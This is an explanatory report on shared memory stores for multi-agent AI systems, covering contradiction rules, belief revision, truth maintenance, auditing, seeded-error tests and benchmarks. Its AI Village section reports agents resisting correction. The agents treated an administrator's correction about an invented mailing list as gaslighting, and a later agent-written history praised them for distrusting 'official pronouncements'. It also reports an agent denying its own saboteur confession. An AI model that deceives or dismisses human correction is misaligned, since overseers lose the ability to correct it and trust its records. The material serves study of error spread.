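The benefit depended on how the changes appeared in the record. When one fact invalidated another indirectly, agents built on the Qwen3.5 model scored 52% with this software, compared with 30% for the best of five alternatives. When the record stated each replacement explicitly, wiping the memory gave the best overall accuracy, 72% against 65%. Chao and colleagues' prototype, which looks for affected memories whenever it stores something new, scored 81% against 59% on a subset of the indirect cases. It used about 2 million tokens per case, four times as many as Xiong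 and colleagues' software. A store with many readers could spread those tokens over many reads, since the check runs once when an agent writes an entry and not every time another agent reads one.

### Ways to settle a contradiction

Once a pair of entries really does conflict, the store needs a rule for choosing between them. The usual rules fail in different circumstances.

| Rule | Suitable for | When it fails |
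|---|---|---|
| Newest wins | Values that change, such as prices | The newer entry repeats an old source |
| Majority wins | Independent observations | Most of the entries copy one origin |
| Most trusted source wins | Questions the source knows well | The source is out of date or describes other conditions |
| Keep both with probabilities | Decisions that cannot wait | Nobody has a basis for the numbers, or summaries drop them |
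| Narrow both claims | Differences of date, definition or conditions | The claims conflict under the same conditions |
| Run a new test | Anything an agent can measure | The test repeats an earlier flaw or costs more than the error |

A rule that keeps the newest entry is easy to program, but it should compare the dates of the observations rather than the dates of writing, because an agent that summarises a two-year-old manual today produces a new entry containing old information. A majority rule can protect a false majority, as Chen and colleagues found with their admission check. Trust in a source should also depend on the subject. A company's documentation is probably right about the commands a service accepts, but a recent measurement may be a better guide to the service's speed.

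Narrowing can go too far. "The service sometimes needs 5 seconds and sometimes 15" is compatible with both entries, but the next agent still wouldn't know how long to wait. Each narrower claim needs to include the condition under which it holds.

Keeping both claims can lead to a better decision than choosing the more likely one. Suppose an agent has to set how long a program waits for a reply, and the evidence gives a 70% chance that 5 seconds is enough and a 30% chance that the program needs 15. Setting 5 seconds when the program needs 15 makes the job fail and loses 10 minutes, while setting 15 when 5 is enough loses only 10 seconds. The expected loss is 0.3 × 600 = 180 seconds with the short setting and 0.7 × 10 = 7 seconds with the long one, so the agent should set 15 seconds even though 5 is probably enough.

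With the same numbers, a perfect test would save at most 7 seconds per job, so it isn't worth running for a single job. If agents will use the entry for 1,000 jobs, the test could save almost two hours. Shared entries justify more testing than private notes because many readers use the same answer.

### What to give up

A contradiction among several entries is harder to resolve than one between two. Suppose a store contains the claims that every server runs version 4 of some software and that version 4 answers refused requests with status 200. Together, these imply that the live server answers refused requests with 200. A reliable test then shows that it answers them with 429. At least one claim must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

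Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out the standard theory of how to revise beliefs in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). The theory, usually called AGM after their initials, represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything those sentences logically imply. To accept a new claim p that conflicts with this set, the agent gives up enough to stop the set implying "not p", and then adds p. The result must be consistent, and the agent should give up no more than necessary.

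In the example, the agent could keep either claim about version 4 without contradicting the test. In the theory, the candidates are the largest parts of the old beliefs that do not imply the rejected conclusion. A selection function, a rule for choosing among those parts, picks one or more of them. If it picks several, the agent keeps only what they have in common. An agent that could not choose between the two claims would give up both, but it could still believe that at least one was true.

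AGM sets conditions that a rational selection function must meet, but the ranking of beliefs has to come from elsewhere, such as the quality of the evidence behind them. It also assumes that the agent accepts the new claim. In a shared store, the new entry may be the mistaken one, so an operator has to decide whether to accept it before applying this part of the theory.

Critics have also objected to one of its rules, recovery, under which an agent that gives up a belief and later adds it back should regain everything it lost. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave the example of a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son, and therefore that she had a child. The reader then discovers that the book is a novel and gives up both beliefs. If a reliable source later states that Cleopatra had a child, recovery would bring back the belief in a son, even though the only reason for it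 was the novel. To avoid this, a store has to record why it contained each claim.

### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores one or more justifications for every belief, each listing the other beliefs it depends on. When a premise is removed, the program withdraws any belief that no longer has a valid justification, then repeats the check for the beliefs that depended on it.

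Suppose a store contains the following six entries about an invented payment service:

- A is a test report that the service accepts 100 requests a minute.
- B is a rule, based on A, that agents should send no more than 100 a minute.
- D is a measurement that a nightly job makes 6,000 requests.
- C is a forecast, based on B and D, that the job will take an hour.
- F is a copy of the service's terms, which tell customers to put their requests in a queue.
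- E is advice to use a queue, which follows from A or, separately, from F.

An agent now discovers that the test in A used the wrong account, so the team withdraws A. B depended on A alone, so it is removed too. C needs both B and D, so it is removed even though D is still valid. E loses one of its two justifications but stays because it keeps the other. D and F also stay.

Even though the forecast has been withdrawn, the job may still take an hour. The store just no longer contains a good reason to expect that. An agent that wrote "the job will not take an hour" would be making a new claim, which would need its own evidence.

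Doyle's justifications can also depend on the absence of a belief. An entry might give the documented limit as a default, to be used unless a test shows a different one. Agents ignore the default while an entry reporting such a test stands, so withdrawing that entry restores the default. The program must also reject circular support. If two entries cite each other and lose their only outside evidence, each will still seem justified unless the program checks whether their support traces back to a premise.

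Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes a system that labels every belief with the smallest sets of assumptions that support it, instead of recalculating after each change. If A, D and F are the assumptions in the example, the labels are as follows.

| Entry | Sets of assumptions that support it | After the withdrawal of A |
|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | Withdrawn |
| B | {A} | Withdrawn |
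| C | {A, D} | Withdrawn |
| D | {D} | Remains |
| E | {A} or {F} | Remains, supported by F |
| F | {F} | Remains |

To withdraw A, the program crosses out every set that contains it. The labels also help locate an unknown error. If the job takes two hours, C is false, so A and D can't both be right. Someone looking for the error would start with those two and could ignore F. This assumes that C follows from B and D. In a store written by language models, the reasoning may be wrong, so the search should include each step of the reasoning as well as each premise.

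Labels can become large. If an entry needs ten others and each of those has two independent sources, 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of sources support it. For an ordinary store, following the recorded links after each withdrawal is usually simpler.

### Entries with no recorded dependencies

Both programs need complete justifications, which agents writing prose rarely supply. A paragraph may rely on five earlier entries but cite only one, or cite an entry only as background. If agents record each real dependency 90% of the time, a chain of five dependencies is fully recorded only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so a program following the recorded links would miss the last entry in about four chains out of ten.

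Agents in the AI Village had long believed that only an administrator could turn on GitHub Pages, a service that publishes websites from stored code. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 discovered that whoever created a project could do it, according to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* (2026). AI Digest runs the Village, and a language model wrote this summary, which warns of possible inaccuracies.

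By then the false belief had reached 18 files of an operations handbook that the agent had started the day before. Opus 4.6 spent several hours correcting the files, a glossary entry and an emergency plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed seven attempts to submit a correction to one section. A record of dependencies would have made the affected passages easier to find, but the agents would still have had to rewrite them.

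*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) proposes a way to track such unfinished repairs. After each change, the system lists everything derived from the changed sources or from items that failed an earlier check. The section with six failed corrections would stay on the list until a correction succeeded.

Software can help recover some missing links. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) uses a model to extract the reasons for each memory from the conversation, but the model is given only part of the store and can miss a reason recorded elsewhere. *PACMI* (2026) passes changes in validity along the links between memories and checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. People had already marked the links in its 100 test cases, so the test does not show whether a system could find them in ordinary text.

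The log of what each agent read, recommended earlier for tracing origins, can also help find conclusions affected by a withdrawn entry, but *MemShift* (2026) notes that it only approximates what a conclusion depends on. If an agent read eight entries and relied on two, the log would link its conclusion to all eight. When somebody withdraws one of the eight, the software should therefore flag the conclusion so that an agent or a person can read it and decide whether it still holds.

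*MemShift* also points out that rewriting an entry is less predictable than rebuilding an application after a programmer changes a file. Build software can safely rebuild whatever the change affects because the same files always produce the same application. A language model may word a rewritten entry differently each time and introduce a new mistake, so the entry needs to pass the admission check again.

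### LLM-Wiki's Error Book

Ming and colleagues designed LLM-Wiki, a Tencent research system that turns documents into linked pages, to be repaired continually. A file called the Error Book records each kind of mistake the system makes, its cause, a rule for avoiding it, a way to verify the repair, and whether the case is still open.

The process has five stages. After the system writes a batch of pages, it looks for errors (discover) and traces each to a cause, such as linking to a page without checking that the page exists (attribute). It turns the cause into a written rule (constrain) and adds it to the instructions for later batches (inject). Every ten batches, it rechecks the faulty pages and closes the cases that no longer show the error (verify and close).

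Two processes repair existing pages. Ordinary code fixes broken links, formatting and index errors after every batch. Less often, a language model fixes problems that require reading the text, including unsupported facts and contradictions between pages. The two processes alternate for three rounds at the end, because one repair can cause another error.

Ming and colleagues measured the Error Book's effect by switching it off and asking 500 questions from each of three collections. They scored answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely an answer's words match those of the reference answer.

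| Question collection | F1 with the Error Book | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.839 | 0.801 |
| MuSiQue | 0.739 | 0.699 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.911 | 0.877 |

The gain of 3.4 to 4.0 points is fairly consistent, but little of it may come from resolving contradictions. Contradictions made up 1.9% to 7.3% of the errors found, while broken links made up 29% to 64%. The system looks for contradictions only in a sample of pages, so their true share could be higher. The comparison also switched off the rules and the repairs together, so their separate effects are unknown.

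Checking pages against source documents finds claims that LLM-Wiki added by mistake. But if two sources disagree, the pages based on them can both pass this check and still contradict each other. Ming and colleagues leave the handling of outdated facts in frequently changing collections to future work.

In August 2026, Kerner looked at the documentation for the beta version of Tencent's Team Memory, a commercial store. It covered ownership, versions and status, but he found no process for correcting or expiring a wrong fact that other agents had already read, or for settling a disagreement between two agents' memories. Users raised the same issues within hours of the launch. A team adopting such a product would need its own procedure, starting with a named person who can withdraw an entry.

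### Retracted papers that scientists still cite

Scientific journals withdraw papers through a formal process called retraction. Publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record at the time, according to a count by *Nature*. Retraction marks a paper as unreliable without deleting it, much as withdrawal does for an entry in a shared store.

Researchers go on citing retracted papers, usually without mentioning the retraction. In *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021), Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Some of the citing researchers may have finished writing before the notice appeared.

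Delay can't explain a case that Schneider and colleagues followed for 11 years in *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report* (2020). In 2008, a journal had retracted a trial of a nutritional treatment for lung disease because of falsified data. Of the 112 later citations whose text the researchers could examine, 107 did not mention the retraction. Other authors then cited some of the citing papers, so false information could reach readers who had never seen the original report.

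Language models can miss retractions too. Mike Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to assess 217 papers 30 times each. All the papers had been retracted or were the subject of serious concerns, but none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The model is old, but even an agent built on a newer one can't learn of a retraction that appears only on the publisher's website if all it has is a copy of the paper's text.

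Store software can attach a warning to every entry that cites a withdrawn one, whereas a publisher can put a notice on a retracted paper but cannot change the papers that cite it. The software can also hide the withdrawn text from ordinary searches but keep it available to anyone who needs to see what earlier agents read.

### The contact list that never existed

Even a clear correction can fail if agents do not believe it. In 2025, four agents in the AI Village were organising a public event in San Francisco. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a 93-person mailing list and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with "93" in its name.

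All four agents then spent four days looking for the missing contacts, though several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed. o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that were not there. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

An administrator also suggested to the agents that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory", in a message quoted in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025). The agents eventually accepted that there was no list.

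Kozobarich describes what appears to be the same incident, though she says the search lasted a day. In her account, the agents interpreted the correction as gaslighting, an attempt to make them doubt their own experience. Their logs showed that they had searched for a document and discussed whether it was real, but this was not evidence that the document existed. An agent later wrote a history of the Village that presented the people who made the correction as wrong and praised the group because it "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

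The agents usually accept correction easily. A few weeks earlier, o3 had planned to pay for a venue with a shared credit card. When an administrator said there was no such card, the agents switched to crowdfunding and ticket sales, according to AI Digest. The contact list was probably harder to correct partly because it had already spread through several agents' notes, along with a file that seemed to confirm it. Each agent that doubted the list could find support for it in another's notes.

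Agents can also give up a correct record too easily. In a game that Kozobarich describes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the public chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the log showing the time of the message. Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat, and some of them began to doubt the log. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

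A withdrawal should therefore meet the same standard of evidence as a new entry. It should name the claim, state what somebody checked, and link to the result. In the game, the chat log should have outweighed Sonnet's denial. For the contact list, an agent could have looked for the earliest record of the 93 names and found only o3's statement and an empty file. The operator also needs to correct every agent's notes, because an announcement in the chat soon drops out of context, while agents reread the false line in their notes at the start of each session.

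## Measuring whether a store adds knowledge or spreads errors

A team that withdraws errors as it finds them still doesn't know how many remain or how many agents have relied on them. To find out, the team has to audit the store, observe what agents do with a known error, and compare agents that use the store with agents that don't. These checks are possible only if the software has recorded, from the beginning, every write, retrieval and withdrawal, and the full text of what agents produced.

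### Four measures

| Measure | Definition | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of false entries | False entries divided by all entries checked | Check a random sample against evidence outside the store |
| Read-weighted share | Reads of false entries divided by all reads of the checked entries | Combine the same sample with the retrieval log |
| Adoption rate | Later entries that assert or rely on a known error, divided by all later entries whose authors had read it | Follow errors from the audit, or plant some in a copy of the store |
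| Time to withdrawal | Time between writing a false entry and withdrawing it | Compare the dates in the log |

*ConsistencyGate* (2026) reports the share of a store's entries that are false, which it calls the contamination rate, and the share of correct facts that the store admits. A team needs both figures because a store that admits almost nothing will contain few errors but be of little use.

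The time to withdrawal is easy to understate, because the log has no withdrawal date for errors still in the store. Suppose a team knows of ten errors. It withdrew four of them after 1, 2, 4 and 9 days, and the other six are still in the store after 30 days. The average for the four is 4 days, but the median for all ten is more than 30 days. The team should also count how often each error was read before it was withdrawn, because an error read 500 times in two days probably did more damage than one read three times in two months.

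### An audit of 300 entries

The auditor first decides what counts as false, including whether to count entries that were true when written but no longer are. The auditor then draws entries at random from the whole store and checks each against a log, a measurement or an original document.

Suppose 12 of 300 sampled entries are false, a share of 4%. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the share in the whole store, where p is the sample share, n the sample size and z = 1.96:

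[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If 4% of a sample of 300 entries are false, the confidence interval for the store's error rate is 2.3% to 6.9%, so a store of 10,000 entries would contain roughly 230 to 690 false ones.

This interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the auditor could not check 30 of the 300 entries, the false share of the sample could be anywhere from 4% to 14%. A checker that wrongly rejects 2% of true entries would also flag about six in a sample with no errors, so a second person should confirm each of the 12 flagged entries.

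Now suppose the retrieval log contains 6,000 reads of the sampled entries, 1,800 of which returned one of the 12 false entries. The read-weighted share is then 30%. False entries were read 150 times each on average, and true ones about 15 times. A manager who saw only the unweighted share, 4%, would think the store was in good condition.

The 30% may depend on very few entries. If one false summary accounted for 1,200 of the reads and the sample had missed it, the read-weighted share would have been 600/4,800, or 12.5%. To get a steadier figure, the auditor can draw 300 reads at random from the log and check the entry behind each one. If 90 of them returned a false entry, the interval is 25% to 35%. This also takes less work, since popular entries come up repeatedly and need only one check.

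Experiments also show the difference between counting errors and counting reads. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, ran teams of six agents for six rounds on a shared store and compared rules for admitting claims. A separate agent, the consumer, then answered questions from the store alone. With agents built on Llama-3.1-8B, a majority rule admitted only 11% of the false claims that agents submitted (and 10% of the true ones). However, the number of times the consumer read the store while it contained a false claim was only 2% lower than when every claim was admitted, because one admitted copy was enough to expose the same readers.

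Merging duplicates can also lower the unweighted share of false entries without removing an error. If the 12 false entries all made the same claim and the software merged them, the sample would have one false entry in 289, or 0.3%, but agents could still read the claim. Li and colleagues saw something similar with Mem0, a memory product that merges duplicates. With Mem0, the store contained a false belief in 50% to 62% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 63% without it.

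### Planting known errors

When an auditor finds the same mistake in several entries, they may not be able to tell whether the agents copied it or made it separately. A seeded-error test removes most of this doubt because the tester plants a falsehood that agents are unlikely to invent themselves. The test has six steps.

1. Copy the store and cut the agents that will use the copy off from real customers, payments and email.
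2. Write harmless errors about matters that training can't have taught the agents, and keep the list of them outside the store.
3. Place some in summaries that agents often read and others in notes on side topics.
4. Make a second copy with the true values in the same places.
5. Give agents the same ordinary tasks on both copies, without telling them about the test.
6. Follow each error through the retrieval log and the later entries, then delete both copies.

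Suppose an invented payment service accepts 60 requests per batch and the tester plants an entry that says 40. A nightly job makes 6,000 requests. Searching later entries for "40" gives the wrong answer for three of these four:

| Later entry | Contains "40" | Adopts the error |
|---|---|---|
| Each batch can hold 40 requests. | Yes | Yes |
| Split any job of more than forty requests. | No | Yes |
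| The nightly job needs 150 batches. | No | Yes |
| An older entry gives the limit as 40, but the log shows 60. | Yes | No |

The third entry is the hardest to find because it shares no number with the planted one. The agent divided 6,000 by 40 to get 150 batches, whereas the true limit would have given 100. Xie and colleagues' definition of adoption covers such cases. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output logically implies the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold without the claim. Mentions that reject the claim do not count. They note that text matching can miss adoption, since agents paraphrase claims and rely on them without stating them.

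The second copy helps identify this kind of reliance. If agents write "150 batches" when using the copy with the planted error and "100 batches" when using the copy without it, the error probably caused the difference. The tester should repeat the task a few times on each copy, because agents' answers also vary by chance. It helps to choose a false value that leads to an unmistakable result.

Suppose agents write 200 entries after reading a planted error. Fifty assert or rely on it, 30 report or reject it, and 120 concern something else. The adoption rate is 25% across all entries and 63% across the 80 that address the error. Both figures are useful, as long as the tester states which entries each one is based on.

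Li and colleagues' experiment, CPB-Live, is close to such a test, although it builds a new store for every run instead of copying an existing one. Its facts are fictional, and the software logs every write and retrieval. When the store held a false belief and nothing that contradicted it, the consumer repeated the belief in 97% to 99% of cases, whether the model was Claude Opus 5 or one of three much smaller ones. This is close to a worst case, since the consumer had no other evidence. As might happen with any store, the log recorded what each agent had retrieved but not which of those beliefs a new claim restated, so the researchers had to rely on what the agents declared.

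### A judge that counted reports as errors

People can't read thousands of later entries, so researchers often use a language model to judge them. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes how such a judge produced a false finding. In June 2026, Rodrigues published a preprint reporting that agents made more errors when they could see all of one another's output, and called this contamination. A later version withdraws the claim. The preprint's runs had saved only the judge's summaries, so Rodrigues re-scored the saved outputs of a rebuilt version of the experiment instead.

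Three agents planned a trip for two travellers. A planner wrote the itinerary, a booking agent arranged flights and hotels, and an adviser covered weather and dining. Six facts were fixed: destination, arrival airport, dates, budget, weather and length of trip. Rodrigues then introduced three errors:

- The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination and airport, and told it to report them in every update.
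- The adviser's instructions gave the weather for the wrong month.
- The planner's data listed only part of the trip, though its instructions gave the correct length.

In one condition the agents exchanged no messages. In the other, called full broadcast, each agent received the others' complete outputs, and each pair also compared summaries to look for contradictions. The original judge, GPT-4o mini, read eight outputs from every trial and flagged each of the six facts that an output contradicted, counting any incompatible statement. The judge could therefore flag a planner that had caught a mistake. For example, if a planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task specified Barcelona, the judge could flag it for naming Lisbon.

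For the re-score, Rodrigues used three models as judges, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They labeled each fact by whether the output asserted a wrong value, only reported a wrong value as somebody else's claim, asserted the right value, or did not address the fact. Each fact got the label that most judges chose. The table shows the average share of the six facts given each label, for agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

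| What counts | No messages (25 trials) | Full broadcast (10 trials) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge: any contradiction | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| New judges: any wrong value mentioned | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| New judges: wrong value only reported | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| New judges: wrong value asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The new judges largely reproduced the original increase when they counted every mention. The increase disappeared when they counted only assertions, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.046 to +0.004. The planner and adviser produced 50 of the outputs judged under full broadcast. They reported the wrong destination as another agent's claim in 49 of these and gave the right destination in the remaining output.

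A calculation shows how large such a false effect can be. The planner and adviser wrote five of every eight judged outputs, and the booking agent's error concerned two of the six facts, the destination and the airport. If both agents mentioned the wrong destination and airport every time, the score would rise by 5/8 × 2/6, or 0.208, even if neither believed them. Their reports added 0.204 to the measured score.

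The correction also has weaknesses. No person has checked the new labels yet, though Rodrigues has set aside 120 outputs for this. To check that the score could detect errors, Rodrigues compared these teams with teams given no errors. The asserted score was 0.120 higher in the teams given errors, but 97% of that difference came from the booking agent, whose instructions required it to state the wrong values. The difference therefore doesn't show that the judges would notice a teammate adopting a wrong value.

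In later trials, with 40 per condition and two Claude models as judges, broadcasting lowered asserted errors by 0.051 if both judges had to agree, but raised them by 0.016 if one was enough. Llama agents asserted the wrong destination in 2 of 40 teammate outputs. Agents may therefore adopt some errors, but far fewer than the original score suggested. The prompts had also told agents to flag discrepancies, but reported errors still increased without those instructions.

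A judge must therefore distinguish outputs that assert a claim from outputs that only mention it. Under Rodrigues's rules, an output that bases any part of a plan on a wrong value counts as asserting it, even if the right value appears elsewhere. If the wrong value appears only as another source's claim, the output counts as reporting it. The judge must quote the words that justify its label so that a person can check it.

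This matters especially in a shared store, where every correction and withdrawal notice has to mention the false claim. A judge that counts mentions would give a store a worse score after someone corrected it, and would score agents that ignored a conflict above agents that recorded it. Researchers who keep the full text of the outputs can fix such a mistake cheaply by re-scoring them. Rodrigues's first re-score took 5,757 judge calls and cost $2.71.

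### Comparing agents with and without the store

A low share of false entries does not show that a store is useful. In Li and colleagues' experiment, one rule admitted a claim only if at least two sources supported it after the software had merged near-duplicates. Under this rule, the consumer gave the false answer in 11% to 18% of cases, but gave the true one in only 13% to 17%. A rule of trusting sources labelled as authoritative did much better, with 6% to 9% false answers and 58% to 65% true ones. But it depended on the labels, and the consumer gave no true answers in scenarios where agents had to combine a background fact with later information.

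The basic control is the same agent on the same tasks without the store. In *Harness the Memory*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their control agent the same prompt with the space for retrieved entries left empty, so that a difference in wording could not explain the result. Li and colleagues also ran teams in which agents could add to the store but not read it, which helps distinguish copied errors from those agents make on their own. To test whether the store is worth the resources it uses, the control also needs an equal budget, as in the comparisons described earlier.

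A team should choose tasks where the store could affect the results. For one set of web-search questions in *MemoryArena*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 830 and removed those that an agent could answer in a single interaction. After people checked the rest, 221 remained. The team should also test more than one kind of task, because Huang and colleagues found that retrieving more entries helped models answer questions about long conversations but could make them worse at carrying out a series of actions.

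Suppose an agent answers 200 questions with and without a store.

| | Right with the store | Wrong with the store |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 108 | 12 |
| Wrong without it | 32 | 48 |

The number of right answers rises from 120 to 140, but 12 answers went from right to wrong. The retrieval log records what the agent had read before giving those 12 answers. Some answers would change between runs even without the store, so the team should run the control twice. If ten answers go from right to wrong between the two control runs, most of the 12 may be due to chance.

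### Repeated runs

A test in which agents write to the store needs repeated runs, because an early mistake can change everything that follows. Each run should begin with a fresh copy of the store and new agent sessions. If the second run starts with what the first one wrote, it continues the first run instead of repeating the test.

The team should also report the result of every run alongside the average. In Chen and colleagues' main test, few runs ended near the mean. Although 68% of runs ended within ten percentage points of the median, the median doesn't show that some stores recovered.

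Runs that share starting conditions can also make a test look larger than it is. Chen and colleagues ran five models from each of nine starting points, for 45 runs in total. Results from the same starting point tended to agree, with a correlation of about 0.69 between models. The five runs from one starting point therefore count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.69), or about 1.3, independent runs under the earlier formula for correlated votes, and all 45 count as about 12.

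For a result near 50%, the standard error is therefore about 14 percentage points instead of the 7.5 that 45 independent runs would give. Adding models hardly helps, because with nine starting points even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 13 independent runs (9/0.69). A team with money for 45 runs would learn more by using 45 different starting points.

Using too few starting points can also hide the problem. Chen and colleagues found that the starting point explained 2% of the variation between runs when they used three starting points, but 69% when they used nine. With 44 starting points, the correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.99 depending on which two models they compared, so the figure of 12 is only approximate.

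Shared starting points help when comparing two arrangements, such as a store with an admission check and the same store without one. Much of the starting point's influence cancels out when the team subtracts one result from the other. In Chen and colleagues' data, such comparisons lost much less information, and 45 of them would be as informative as roughly 31 to 39 independent ones. The best plan is therefore to use many starting points and run every arrangement from each.

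### What current benchmarks test

Most published tests of agent memory do not cover stores that agents write for one another. Huang and colleagues surveyed 52 memory systems from 2023 to 2026 and found that two benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, made up 62% of all benchmark use. Both consist of questions about long conversations prepared in advance. A memory system may write its own notes on these conversations, but its answers are not added to the material that later questions cover.

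| Benchmark | Where the stored material comes from | Agents' own conclusions affect later tasks | Several agents share the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo and LongMemEval | Prepared conversations | No | No |
| MemoryAgentBench | Prepared text, supplied in stages | No | No |
| Evo-Memory | The agent's work on earlier, separate tasks | Yes | No |
| MemoryArena | The agent's earlier sessions on the same task | Yes | No |
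| CPB-Live | Claims by six agents | Yes | Yes |

*EvoMemBench* (2026) covers both kinds of material. One of its six datasets, taken from MemoryAgentBench, supplies facts gradually, and four others test memory carried from one episode to the next.

MemoryArena is the most thorough of these tests of an agent's ability to use what it wrote earlier. Its 701 tasks take 57 actions on average, and later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that has bought a 75-inch television must remember the size when it chooses a stand in a later session. In tests by He and colleagues, agents with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo, a conversation benchmark, did poorly on these tasks. A high score on a conversation benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent will use a working store well.

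Researchers have paid less attention to shared stores. *GateMem* (2026) tests a memory shared by several people with different access rights. It checks whether the agent gives useful answers, withholds restricted material from people without access to it, and forgets what it should delete. These checks would help a team test its withdrawals, but they do not measure how a false conclusion spreads from one agent to another.

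Of these benchmarks, CPB-Live comes closest to measuring that. Its runs last six rounds and start with invented facts, so its percentages can't be applied directly to a store that a team has filled over several months. To get figures for its own store, the team would have to plant errors in a copy of it and test that copy with its own search method and models.
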